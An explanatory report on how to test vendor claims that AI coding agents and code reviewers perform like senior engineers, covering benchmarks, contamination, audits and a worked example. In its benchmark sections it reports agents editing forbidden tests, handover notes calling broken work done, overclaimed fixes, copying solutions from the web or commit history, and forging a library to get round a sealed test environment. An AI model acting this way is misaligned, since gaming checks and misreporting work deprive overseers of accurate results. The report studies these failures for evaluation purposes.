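# How to test claims that AI coding assistants and code reviewers perform like senior engineers

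## AI coding tools and the claims made for them

AI coding tools, generally called coding assistants, use a large language model to write, change or check software. A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and code and produces more of both. The simplest assistants suggest the next few lines while a programmer types. A coding agent reads a codebase (all the source files of a program), edits files and runs commands until it has completed a task. An AI code reviewer reads a change proposed by a person or an agent and comments on its faults. OpenAI sells Codex, Anthropic sells Claude Code, GitHub sells Copilot, and Cognition sells an agent named Devin.

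Since 2025, several sellers have compared AI coding tools with senior engineers. "Senior" is a job grade in most software companies. Definitions vary, but a senior engineer is roughly someone who can take a vaguely worded problem, work out what to build, build it with little supervision and catch other people's mistakes.

### How a change gets into a program

The login code in Django, a popular framework for building websites, had a small bug that made it query the database even when nobody had supplied a username. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes both the bug report and the eventual fix.

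Such a bug is first reported as an issue, a written entry on the project's list of things to fix. A developer then finds the function responsible and edits it. Here the fix was two lines that make the function stop at once if the username or the password is missing. A careful developer also adds a test, a short program that calls the function without a username and fails if the function queries the database.

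The developer then submits the edits as a pull request (PR), a proposed change that others review before it becomes part of the codebase. A server immediately runs the project's existing tests and scans the new lines with linters, which are programs that use fixed rules to flag suspicious or untidy code. A colleague then reads the change and asks why the fix covers passwords too, when the report mentioned only a missing username, and whether anything elsewhere relies on the old behaviour. The developer answers or revises, perhaps several times, until a maintainer, who has the authority to accept or reject changes, merges the PR.

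A coding agent can read an issue, search the code, make the edit, run the tests and open a pull request. An AI code reviewer usually checks the pull request before a human does. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts extremely efficient but pricey code checking tool for developers* (2026) places the reviewer that Anthropic launched in March of that year at this stage. A good reviewer has to look beyond the edited lines, because a change that is correct in itself can still break code in another file. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had trained a version of Codex to move through the codebase, trace dependencies and run the code and its tests while reviewing. A month later, GitHub's *New public preview features in Copilot code review* (2025) described a reviewer that combines a language model with conventional rule-based checkers and can pass the faults it finds to GitHub's coding agent to fix.

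By late 2026 the roles of coding assistant and code reviewer had begun to merge. Hale (2026), in *Good news for AI coders*, reported on Claude Ship, an Anthropic product that reviews PRs and also ships fixes on its own. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the Claude model writes roughly 90% of Claude Code's source at Anthropic, and that one PR there went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes how the same team now runs automated checks and AI review first, then bases human approval on the risk of the change. This affects how to read the evidence below, because a merged PR used to imply that at least one other person had read and accepted the code, and in a team that works this way it may not.

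### Benchmarks, harnesses and confidence intervals

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so different tools can take the same test. The best known for coding agents is SWE-bench, released in 2023. It uses resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the pull request that resolved it. According to OpenAI's description, the model gets the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch, meaning a set of edits. The grading program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Those in the second pass both before and after the fix, and are included to catch anything the patch breaks. The model never sees these tests, and it gets credit for a task only if all of them pass.

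The Django bug is one of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI released this subset of SWE-bench in 2024 after software engineers had checked 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers checking each one. For well over a year, AI companies quoted scores on it when releasing nearly every new model. OpenAI stopped quoting scores in February 2026, when an audit found that some tests rejected correct fixes and some models could reproduce the answers from memory.

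Even with perfect tests, a pass would mean only that the code works. The code could still be hard to read or twice as long as necessary, and a maintainer might well refuse to merge it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from Cognition that tries to account for such problems. More than 20 open-source maintainers built its 150 tasks from their own projects, and a solution fails if it doesn't meet every criterion that a maintainer would consider essential.

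A coding tool's performance can also depend on its harness, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and a loop to work in. Devin is largely a harness: Cognition builds the agent and can put different companies' models inside it. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) mentions that Cognition's Silas Alberti has tried nearly every Claude model in Devin. The same model can score differently in two harnesses, so a score applies to the model and harness together. Procedure can matter too. When the technology publication Every tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a code-rewriting benchmark, the model did best when carrying out a plan that a competitor's model had written.

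Interpreting a score also requires a confidence interval. If a tool solves 30 of 50 tasks, it scores 60%, but it would probably score slightly differently on 50 new tasks of the same kind because the result depends partly on chance. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the score, calculated by a method that captures the tool's true success rate about 95 times in 100. For 30 out of 50, the interval is roughly 46% to 74%. For 300 out of 500, also 60%, it narrows to about 56% to 64%. FrontierCode's hardest subset has 50 tasks, so a five-point lead on it could easily be noise.

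### What the vendors have said

The leader of OpenAI's Codex team made the bluntest version of the claim at DevDay 2025, the company's developer conference. The investor Tunguz reported the announcement that "Codex is now a senior engineer" in *OpenAI Calls Codex a Senior Engineer*. There was some showmanship in it, since the rest of the sentence invited people to have Codex do its own paperwork.

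Cognition was more careful in its mock performance review of Devin, which pablordoricaw, in *Devin*, dates to November 2025. It rated the agent "senior-level at codebase understanding but junior at execution". Devin could explain a system of millions of lines to a new engineer, and it did well on clearly specified jobs that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. It could not independently take an ambiguous project from start to finish, as a senior engineer could, and it usually did worse when people changed the requirements halfway through. The review is unusually useful for a vendor's claim because Cognition identified parts of the job that its product could not do.

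For code review, the claim came from Augment Code, another seller of coding tools. On 11 December, Utture (2025) wrote in *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects* that Augment's reviews "feel like a senior engineer rather than a lint bot" and are "closer to a senior teammate than an automated assistant". Feeling like a senior engineer is a weaker claim than performing like one, but buyers in a hurry may miss the difference.

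By late 2026, the companies' product pages emphasized the job title less and the abilities behind it more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, calls that model "the best model for software engineering to date". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November, says its newest model has "strong architectural judgment" and can take on "large, loosely defined problems" across several codebases, working for days at a time. Anthropic was advertising its model for the kind of ambiguous work that Cognition's review, a year earlier, had said Devin could not do alone. The job title came from the press, in TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, published the day after Anthropic's launch. At many companies, staff engineer is the grade above senior.

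Models improved a great deal in that year, and the later claims may simply be true. The question is what would show it.

### Four kinds of evidence

Vendors back these statements with public benchmark scores, internal benchmarks, usage figures and customer stories. They tend to mix these kinds of evidence on one page, but each kind supports a different claim.

At best, a public benchmark score shows how often one model in one harness solves a known set of tasks, under rules that outsiders can inspect. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 lists 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a newer version of Cognition's benchmark, against 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. That is decent evidence that Fable is better than Astra at this sort of task, but little evidence of how either compares with a senior engineer, because the table includes five models and no engineers. In Augment's comparison, Utture ranked seven tools on fifty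 PRs, using a list of faults that a competent human reviewer should catch. Augment ranked first, finding 55% of the faults. No human reviewer took the test, so it doesn't show whether a senior engineer would have found 50% or 95%.

An internal benchmark is one that a company builds from its own tasks and scores itself. At best, it shows that one tool beats another on work the company cares about. A typical example is *GPT-6 Astra review* (2026) by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer. CodeRabbit found that Astra caught about 4% more of its labelled bugs than OpenAI's previous model and 22% more than Anthropic's Opus 5. These relative gains are hard to interpret without the underlying catch rates, since "22% more" could mean a rise from 50 bugs in a hundred to 61, or from 10 to about 12. An advantage of private tasks is that their answers are less likely to be in the models' training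 data. Internal benchmarks can also compare tools with people. On Every's benchmark, where the task is to rewrite a badly made codebase as a senior engineer would, GPT-5.5 scored 62.5 on its best run, while human senior engineers scored in the high 80s and low 90s. This is much closer to the right kind of comparison than anything in the vendors' tables, although outsiders still have to trust Every's choice of task and its grading.

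Usage figures can show, at best, that people who have the tool rely on it and accept what it produces. They don't support Tunguz's argument that OpenAI's internal data backed up the "senior engineer" claim. In that data, 92% of technical staff used Codex daily and shipped 70% more PRs per week, but engineers also use a text editor daily, and a gifted intern could raise a team's PR count. Willison (2026) relays, in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that an Anthropic tool called Claude Tag lands 65% of that team's product engineering PRs. Without information on how hard those PRs were, who specified them and how much correction they took, this figure shows only that the tool is useful to its makers. Cognition reported that teams merged 67% of Devin's PRs, up from 34% a year before, in the same document that graded Devin a junior at execution.

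Customer stories show, at best, that a tool once did a particular job well for a particular organisation. Anthropic relayed in June 2026 that its Fable 5 model had carried out a migration (a systematic rewrite to fit a new version or framework) across 50 million lines of code at the payments company Stripe in a day, and that a team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* reports that Mercedes-Benz cut an eight-month modernisation project to eight days. The human figure in such stories is normally an estimate, because few companies do the same migration both by hand and with the tool. Some stories give no human figure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, refers to "otherwise-infeasible software migrations" by its own engineers. Migrations also favour the tools because they are large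 and repetitive, with a clear definition of done. Cognition listed them among Devin's junior-level strengths.

The other problem with stories is that vendors do not publish the unimpressive ones, which appear elsewhere. For example, PC Gamer's *Anthropic introduces Claude Code Review* quotes the head of AI at Hedgineer, a financial software firm, who compared the new product with the free setup already available and found, apart from some convenience, "absolutely NO additional functionality or improvement". An Anthropic engineer replied that the new tool uses more computing power and tends to catch harder bugs. Neither remark settles whether the new product is better.

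### Who needs to know

Buyers have the most immediate reason to care whether these claims are true. Augment Code put the average price of its reviews at about $1.50 each in December 2025 and invited comparison with the cost of a senior engineer's time. PC Gamer reported that Anthropic's reviews generally average $15 to $25. A company that handles 1,000 PRs a month would pay Augment Code about $1,500 or Anthropic $15,000 to $25,000. Either price is a bargain if the tool replaces a senior engineer's careful reading. If the engineer still has to read everything, the company pays the fee on top of the salary, and the tool is worth buying only if it catches what people miss. Published scores are a poor guide to which result a buyer will get. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, observes that providers trust or cherry-pick different benchmarks,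 which makes it hard to choose an agent for a given job.

Managers have to decide how much code checking to give up, and they are under pressure to give up some. Anthropic says in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its code output per engineer tripled in a year, that review became the bottleneck and that many PRs now get only a skim. In 2025, Cognition advised keeping a human reviewer because there is no straightforward way to verify code quality. A manager who believes the tool reviews like a senior engineer will reasonably ignore that advice. If the manager is wrong, faults that a senior engineer would have caught will reach customers, and fewer and fewer people on the team will understand the codebase.

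Forecasters of AI progress use the same numbers to estimate when agents will be able to do a senior engineer's work. Building AI systems is largely programming, so that timing bears on how fast AI development itself might go. OpenAI tracks and forecasts autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for preparing for severe risks from its own models, and for a year and a half SWE-bench Verified was a standard gauge. OpenAI's audit then concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Anyone who extrapolated from those scores was therefore partly forecasting how well models would remember old bug fixes.

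## Turning "senior-level" into a claim that can fail

### What the grade covers

Software companies define engineering levels in career ladders, documents that describe what an engineer at each level should be able to do. Managers use them to decide promotions. A higher level generally means that the company will trust an engineer with a larger part of a problem.

*Engineering Competency Matrix*, a template anyone may reuse, has six grades, from associate engineer to principal engineer, with senior engineer third. An associate works within a single task. An engineer at the next grade handles an epic, a larger piece of work made up of several tasks, and a senior engineer's skills have to extend across a whole team's work. The grades above add business stakeholders, then several teams, then the whole organisation. As the grades rise, the emphasis moves from doing the work to guiding and mentoring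 the people who do it.

Engineers with wider scope usually get vaguer requests. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, contrasts a junior engineer, who usually gets a well-defined problem, with a staff engineer, who gets a request like "make this faster". The staff engineer has to find out what is slow and whether fixing it is worth the extra complexity. This takes design judgment and independence, because there may be nobody else on the team who knows the answer. Heiner and colleagues attribute much of a staff engineer's value to noticing what the request leaves out, such as a risk that nobody mentioned or a side effect of the obvious fix.

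SWE-bench and similar benchmarks remove most of this work before the agent starts. Somebody has already noticed the problem, decided that it deserves a fix and written it down. The agent has no colleagues, and grading ends once the tests have run. The agent only has to carry out one task, which is the scope of an associate engineer in the matrix. Some of the tasks are too hard for an associate, but even a perfect score would be no evidence that the agent could have spotted the problem itself or talked a product manager out of an unwise feature.

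### Why a single grade suits people better than tools

Companies also give coding tests to people, and the results are a rough proxy for skills the tests don't measure. Someone who writes excellent code has usually spent years working in teams and learned much of the rest of the job by doing so.

Cognition tried to grade its own agent, Devin, against a traditional competency matrix for *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*. This was difficult because human engineers "tend to cluster around a level", while Devin's ratings were split between senior and junior, and because Devin combined unlimited capacity for work with poor soft skills. Cognition gave up on a single grade and listed strengths and weaknesses instead.

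A single overall grade could be misleading. The ladder in Techvify's *Cheat sheet*, from a company that writes software for clients, scores engineers from 1 to 5 on eight competencies and gives technical mastery the most weight. The expected scores rise more or less together. At the fourth of five levels, an engineer should have a 5 for technical mastery and a 4 for everything else, and the level corresponds to an overall score between 3.7 and 4.4. A tool that got a 1 for communication and mentoring and a 5 for everything else would have a weighted average of about 4.1. Its minimum scores for working with a team would not stop it from being placed on the same level as people who lead teams.

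The weaknesses have persisted through several generations of models. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) says that models still struggle to infer what a user wants, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term consequences of a change, so people have to step in. Cognition had a reason to stress these gaps because it was introducing a benchmark meant to capture them, though it also sells an agent that has them.

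### Short requests and tasteful solutions

Snorkel AI (2026), another data company, announced Senior SWE-Bench in July with researchers from Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They argued that most benchmarks spell out too much, as if the agents were junior engineers. The benchmark's 100 tasks come from real pull requests in 12 open-source projects, and half are private.

At launch, Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* illustrated the difference with two instructions. One was a 639-character chat message, like one an engineer might send a colleague, with no code in it. The other was a 6,008-character task from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that also uses real code changes. The task is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue, and the instructions specify the functions to write, the files to put them in and what each function should return.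 Snorkel picked both texts and they describe different tasks, so the ninefold difference in length may not be typical.

The bug tasks are vague in another way. In one that Snorkel AI has since published, an engineer reports that a database's backlog keeps growing until someone restarts the system, though customers notice nothing. The problem always seems to start after a transaction whose changes were split across several fragments of the database's log. The engineer doesn't identify any line of code, and reading the code may not be enough to find the cause, because Snorkel chose bugs whose original fixes had required investigating the running program with logs, performance measurements or careful steps to reproduce the fault.

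Vague requests make grading harder. If the instruction doesn't name a function, two correct solutions may give it different names, and a fixed test that calls one will fail the other. For feature tasks, Snorkel uses a validation agent, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which follows an expert's recipe to write tests that fit each submitted solution. Snorkel checked each recipe by running the agent three times on the reference solution and three times on an empty change, and rejected tasks where the reference failed or the empty change passed. This check rules out gross errors, but it is weaker evidence about harder cases, such as a correct solution that takes an unusual approach.

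A solution that passes the fixed tests and the validation agent's tests is a "basic solve". A "tasteful solve" has to meet all six of these conditions:

| Condition | What the solution must achieve |
|---|---|
| Verifiers | Pass every test written in advance |
| Validation | Pass the validation agent's tests, where the task uses them |
| Rubric | Score above 0.5 on criteria written for the task |
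| Bloat | Stay below 2× on a measure of excess code |
| Codebase practice | Score above 2 out of 5 for fitting the project's style, patterns, libraries, level of abstraction and documentation |
| Relative taste | Score above 2 out of 5 for minimality, approach, hygiene, fluency and craftsmanship, judged against an expert's solution |

Two language models score practice and relative taste, and Snorkel averages their scores. Snorkel deliberately set low thresholds for both and calibrated them against human reviewers.

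Claude Opus 4.8 led at launch, with a tasteful solve in 24.0% of its runs. Snorkel AI reported that Claude Fable 5 later led with 29.1%. By late November, Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 39.3%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 36.8%. Better models don't account for all of that rise. The tasks or the scoring probably changed too, because Opus 4.8 went from 24.0% to 30.5% between the launch and November leaderboards, and GPT-5.5 went from 16.0% to 29.5%, with the same harness and effort setting. On the November leaderboard alone, Opus 5.5 is about nine points ahead of Opus 4.8.

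Opus 5.5 had a basic solve rate of 61.8%, but more than a third of its working solutions failed the extra quality conditions. The older Opus 5 had a slightly higher basic solve rate, 62.1%, but a tasteful solve rate of only 34.7%.

### Requirements that colleagues hold

In a real company, colleagues often know the details that a short request leaves out. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests whether agents can get those details from them. The benchmark has 101 development assignments in 101 real codebases. Each assignment places the agent in a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues, who have different responsibilities and know only part of what the agent needs.

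*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a test in which the agent starts with a handoff note of just over 200 words. It can also search a project board, documents, chat histories and old code changes. On average, six colleagues hold the important requirements, and some of the evidence conflicts. The agent has eight hours to question people, write the code, test it and leave a handover note. The reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines across 60 files on average. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes.

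The two leading models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed only seven and eight of the 101 assignments, respectively. None of the other nine models completed more than one. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged no messages to colleagues and learned roughly 2% of the requirements those colleagues held.

Xuan tested whether poor questioning explained the failures by giving two models the complete requirements at the start. Astra's share of passed tests rose by about 16 points, to nearly 79%, but it completed the same number of assignments as before. Seed Evolving showed the same pattern. Better questions would have helped these models write more of the right code, but not complete more assignments.

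Xuan's closer analysis of Opus 5.5 found failures at every stage. The model sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements its colleagues held. One reason was that it often didn't follow up after a colleague asked it to wait (153 times out of 450, according to Cornelißen). It also failed to implement requirements it had identified. Of the 826 requirements its handover notes listed as done, 255 failed their tests.

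That last figure matters most for independence, because if nearly a third of the items an engineer marks as finished are broken, someone else has to check all of them. The agents also changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that explicitly forbade changing existing tests.

The completion rate needs more caution because a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the colleagues, and real ones might be more forthcoming or much less so. The size of the jobs and the all-or-nothing rule probably also explain much of the low figure. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested agents on a nine-hour day of general office work with 15 simulated colleagues, and also required them to meet every responsibility. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of those days, although 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. The best model can therefore coordinate with simulated colleagues fairly well when it doesn't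 also have to write thousands of lines of code.

### Unstated risks and unnecessary work

Part of a senior engineer's job is to point out when a request is a mistake. The 60 tasks in sudo L7, all written by engineers at staff level or above, test for this. An AI grader checks each attempt against a hidden list of criteria, and 203 of the 374 criteria that can fail an attempt concern something other than whether the code works.

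One task asks the agent to fix a typo in a variable in Terraform, a tool for describing servers and networks in code. Applying the one-line fix could replace a load balancer, the component that spreads traffic across servers. A good engineer would fix the typo and give a warning before anyone deployed it. In another task, a user of a charitable-giving app asks for a way to split donations between organisations. Opus 5.5 built one, with 267 passing tests, even though the app already had the feature and Opus had come across the relevant code while working.

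Honest reporting counts as well. When asked to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy, Opus 5.5 repaired more than the cheaper Sonnet 5.5, but it failed because its report opened by saying it had fixed the labelling when known problems remained. Sonnet passed by describing the one bug it had fixed and what it couldn't fix without the actual data.

On the November leaderboard, Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6% and Opus 5.5 passed 46.1%. These differences are small enough to be noise. Thirteen of the 19 models passed less than a fifth of their attempts. The agents had nobody to consult during an attempt and could ask a question only in the final report, so these scores are little evidence of how they would work with colleagues.

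### Would a senior engineer do better than a junior one?

A test of seniority should give senior engineers higher scores than junior ones. Nobody has shown that any of these three benchmarks does. Snorkel's leaderboard lists 23 models and no people, and Xuan's main results compare eleven models with each other. Engineers wrote the sudo L7 tasks and helped check the grading, but Heiner and colleagues report no scores for people attempting the tasks. Three candidate AI graders agreed with an engineer on 85% to 86% of individual criteria, about as often as a second engineer did. This agreement supports the grading, but it doesn't show whether staff engineers meet the criteria more often than new graduates.

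There are specific reasons to doubt that these benchmarks separate senior engineers from junior ones. Snorkel ties its tasks to seniority by taking most of them from pull requests by people with at least 100 commits (saved sets of changes) in the project. A commit count measures familiarity with one codebase, and experienced people make plenty of easy changes. On SWE-CoWork, seniors and juniors might both score close to zero, because few engineers of any grade could add 3,000 working lines to an unfamiliar codebase in eight hours. In sudo L7, every task began with something that a frontier model got wrong, but what is hard for a model may be easy for a person. A junior who had used the donation app for a week might well have known that it could split donations.

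Giving senior and junior engineers the same tasks would settle whether the benchmarks measure seniority. Until someone does that, the benchmarks should be read as tests of particular abilities, such as following up on questions or noticing an unstated risk. Buyers can use them to assess those abilities without accepting the "senior" label.

### Rewriting a vendor's claim

Larkfield is an invented company that sells booking software to dental clinics. Its 40 engineers, eight of them senior, open about 4,800 pull requests a year. A vendor tells Larkfield that its AI code reviewer "reviews like a senior engineer".

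No result could contradict that sentence. If the tool misses a bug that double-books patients, the vendor can answer that senior engineers miss bugs too. If it leaves twenty trivial comments on a small change, well, so do some senior engineers. Larkfield's head of engineering therefore rewrites the claim:

> On pull requests that Larkfield's engineers opened in the past year, the share of serious faults that version 4.2 of the tool catches is at most ten percentage points below the share that Larkfield's senior engineers catch. The tool averages at most one more wrong comment per pull request than they do.

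The task population is Larkfield's own pull requests, because a good result on popular open-source projects might not carry over to dental booking software. The tool and the engineers must see each pull request as its author first submitted it, since later versions no longer contain the faults that the original reviewers caught. The claim also specifies the tool's version, so the vendor can't dismiss a bad result by saying the tool has since been updated.

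The comparison group is Larkfield's eight senior engineers, each working without the tool on pull requests they haven't seen before. They get as long as they would normally spend. The test plan has to specify that time, because engineers who are rushed are much easier to outperform.

Larkfield counts a fault as serious if it would cause an outage, lose data, produce a wrong booking or force the company to undo the change. Two engineers who take no other part in the test decide which faults qualify before anyone sees the tool's comments. Without the limit on wrong comments, a tool could catch every fault by flagging every line.

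The margin depends on how much harm mistakes do. Larkfield knows of about 200 pull requests from the past year with one serious fault each. If the tool replaced senior reviewers and its catch rate on those faults were ten percentage points lower than theirs, about 20 more a year would get past review. The head of engineering decides that she could accept this in return for the time saved, though a maker of insulin pumps presumably couldn't.

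Larkfield then has to say which result would refute the claim. It mixes the 200 faulty pull requests with 200 ordinary ones and gives all 400 to the tool and to the engineers, 50 to each engineer. Suppose the engineers catch 140 of the 200 faults, or 70%. A simple calculation that treats the two sets of reviews as independent gives these 95% confidence intervals:

| Faults the tool catches | Difference from the engineers | 95% confidence interval | Verdict on fault-finding |
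|---|---|---|---|
| 96 (48%) | 22 points behind | 13 to 31 points behind | Refuted |
| 110 (55%) | 15 points behind | 6 to 24 points behind | Undecided |
| 142 (71%) | 1 point ahead | 8 points behind to 10 ahead | Supported |

Larkfield rejects the claim if the whole interval is more than ten points behind the engineers, and accepts this half of the claim if the whole interval is better than that. In the middle case, the tool looks worse than the engineers, but the test is too small to show that it misses the margin. Larkfield shouldn't buy the tool based on that result, and the vendor shouldn't advertise it. The tool can also fail by making too many wrong comments. Larkfield counts these on the 200 ordinary pull requests because those are closer to its daily work.

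A tool could pass this test without performing like a senior engineer. If Larkfield's junior engineers also catch 70% of the faults, the tool has matched an engineer, but not specifically a senior one. The rewritten claim also leaves out the teaching that a good reviewer does, and the occasional suggestion that a change shouldn't be made at all. If Larkfield is paying for those, it needs separate claims with their own outcomes. It should agree on all the claims with the vendor before the first review, because afterwards whoever dislikes the result is likely to argue that the pull requests were unusual.

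## Choosing the coding tasks

Larkfield can test an AI code reviewer on pull requests its engineers have already written. Testing a coding agent takes more preparation, because Larkfield has to turn each old pull request back into a task, with the codebase as it stood before the change, a written request, and a way to tell whether the agent's version works. SWE-bench and its successors were built this way from open-source projects, and between them they have had most of the problems that can arise.

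### Which work the tasks represent

SWE-bench Verified is well known but covers a narrow range of work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that Django supplies nearly half of the 500 problems and that five projects supply more than 80%. The engineers who vetted the problems estimated that an experienced engineer could fix about 90% of them in under an hour. This narrowness is an unintended result of how the problems were selected. The benchmark's builders kept only merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, and the vetting then removed problems with vague descriptions. These two filters let through small, well-defined bug fixes but exclude most larger or messier jobs.

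Labels such as "bug fix" and "feature" are a poor guide to what a benchmark contains. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compared the reference solutions to 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks on three measures: spread, novelty and centrality. Spread is mainly the share of the codebase's folders that a change reaches. Novelty is the number of added lines divided by the total added and deleted, so a change that adds 90 lines and deletes 10 scores 0.9. Centrality combines the changed code's links to the rest of the program, its complexity and how often people have edited it recently. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures. Even the three "feature" benchmarks contained different kinds of work. One uses changes that add new functions and gives the agent their names, another allows only edits to existing functions, and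 the third deletes working code and has the agent restore it.

Agents' successful runs tended to involve compact changes to less central code. A team whose changes spread across the codebase therefore has reason to expect a lower success rate than agents achieve on a benchmark of compact fixes. The team can measure how compact its own merged changes are, and how central the code they touch is, to see how much they differ from the benchmark's.

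Once a team knows which work it cares about, it should draw tasks from that work at random. Benchmark builders often don't, because they want tasks on which models score differently. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build benchmarks from merged changes at Meta. On the first set of tasks for one group of teams, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 70% and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%, too close to tell apart. The agent then searched for larger changes, of at least 50 lines across three to six files, and replaced 81 of the 96 tasks. On the revised set, Opus passed 67% and Sonnet 59%. Choosing tasks this way is sensible for finding out which model is better, but bad for finding out how much of those teams' ordinary work either model can do, because the new search left out the small changes that are part of that work.

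### Answers the model has already seen

Training on public code may expose a model to a benchmark's answers, which is called contamination. OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that looked almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from Django, required an `edit_only` parameter that the request didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1.

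For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix to Django's login code described earlier when given part of the bug report's title. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and solution when given only the task's ID. These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how common this was across the benchmark. Remembering the original fix is especially useful on unfair tasks because it supplies details missing from the request.

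Outsiders can run a cruder check by giving a model the start of a piece of code from a repository and comparing its next 50 tokens (word fragments) with the original. *DevOps-Gym* (2026) does this and reports apparent contamination of about 10% even in the cleanest repositories, because so much code is standard phrasing, so a match is only a hint that the model has seen the code before. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimates which bug-fixing tasks a model has probably seen, and finds that closed models score significantly lower on the rest. Some vendors make a similar correction themselves. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), when Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it screened several SWE-bench variants for signs of memorisation and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores.

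An agent may also be able to look up an answer it hasn't memorized. A codebase normally comes with its commit history, the record of every saved change, and a carelessly prepared benchmark may include the commits made after the bug report, one of which is the fix. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 after finding that some models had copied solutions from commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

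The public web leaked even more fixes. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro for Cursor, which sells a coding tool. An AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix, mostly from the web. When Cursor removed the repository history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Runs that retrieved the fix had accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points, but it lost only 14, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks unaided. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, so part of Opus 4.8's apparent improvement over it came from better searching.

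Scale AI, which publishes SWE-Bench Pro, had the same problem. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. It still solved only 237 of those tasks with GitHub blocked.

The stricter of two ways to deal with this is to seal the test environment. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes runs with no network access and no code history from after the bug report. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the code history and blocking GitHub's addresses, and warns that stronger models may find other routes. Dan and colleagues found such workarounds, with agents that couldn't download a software library sometimes forging one on the test machine. The team therefore now applies each patch to a clean copy of the codebase before grading it.

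The alternative is to give the agent internet access and check how it was used. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* does this with its version of FrontierCode, and an agent that looks up the original solution scores zero. This is closer to real work, since engineers regularly read documentation, but it depends on a complete record of each run and an auditor who reads it correctly.

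### What OpenAI's audits found

Hiding the answers from the model does not make an unfair task fair. OpenAI has audited two benchmarks for unfair tasks.

In the February audit, OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4%, or about 82. Because the audit covered only these hard problems, the flawed share of all 500 is at least 16%, well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier. A model that fails all 82 can't score above 84%, and the best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so further progress on the benchmark would have meant little even without contamination.

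OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

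The audit sorted the problems into four main faults. One is overly strict tests, which reject correct solutions over details that weren't in the request. OpenAI had found a clear example in SWE-bench Verified, in a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The tests import a helper function by the name the original developer gave it, `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the request, so a working solution that calls the function anything else fails before the tests start.

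An underspecified prompt leaves out something that the tests require and that the agent couldn't reasonably infer. For example, one pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues with a function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described issue but fail on the other two.

Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete work passes. Dan and colleagues found an example in Flipt, an open-source program. The task is to add a cache, which stores results for reuse. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores or returns anything would pass.

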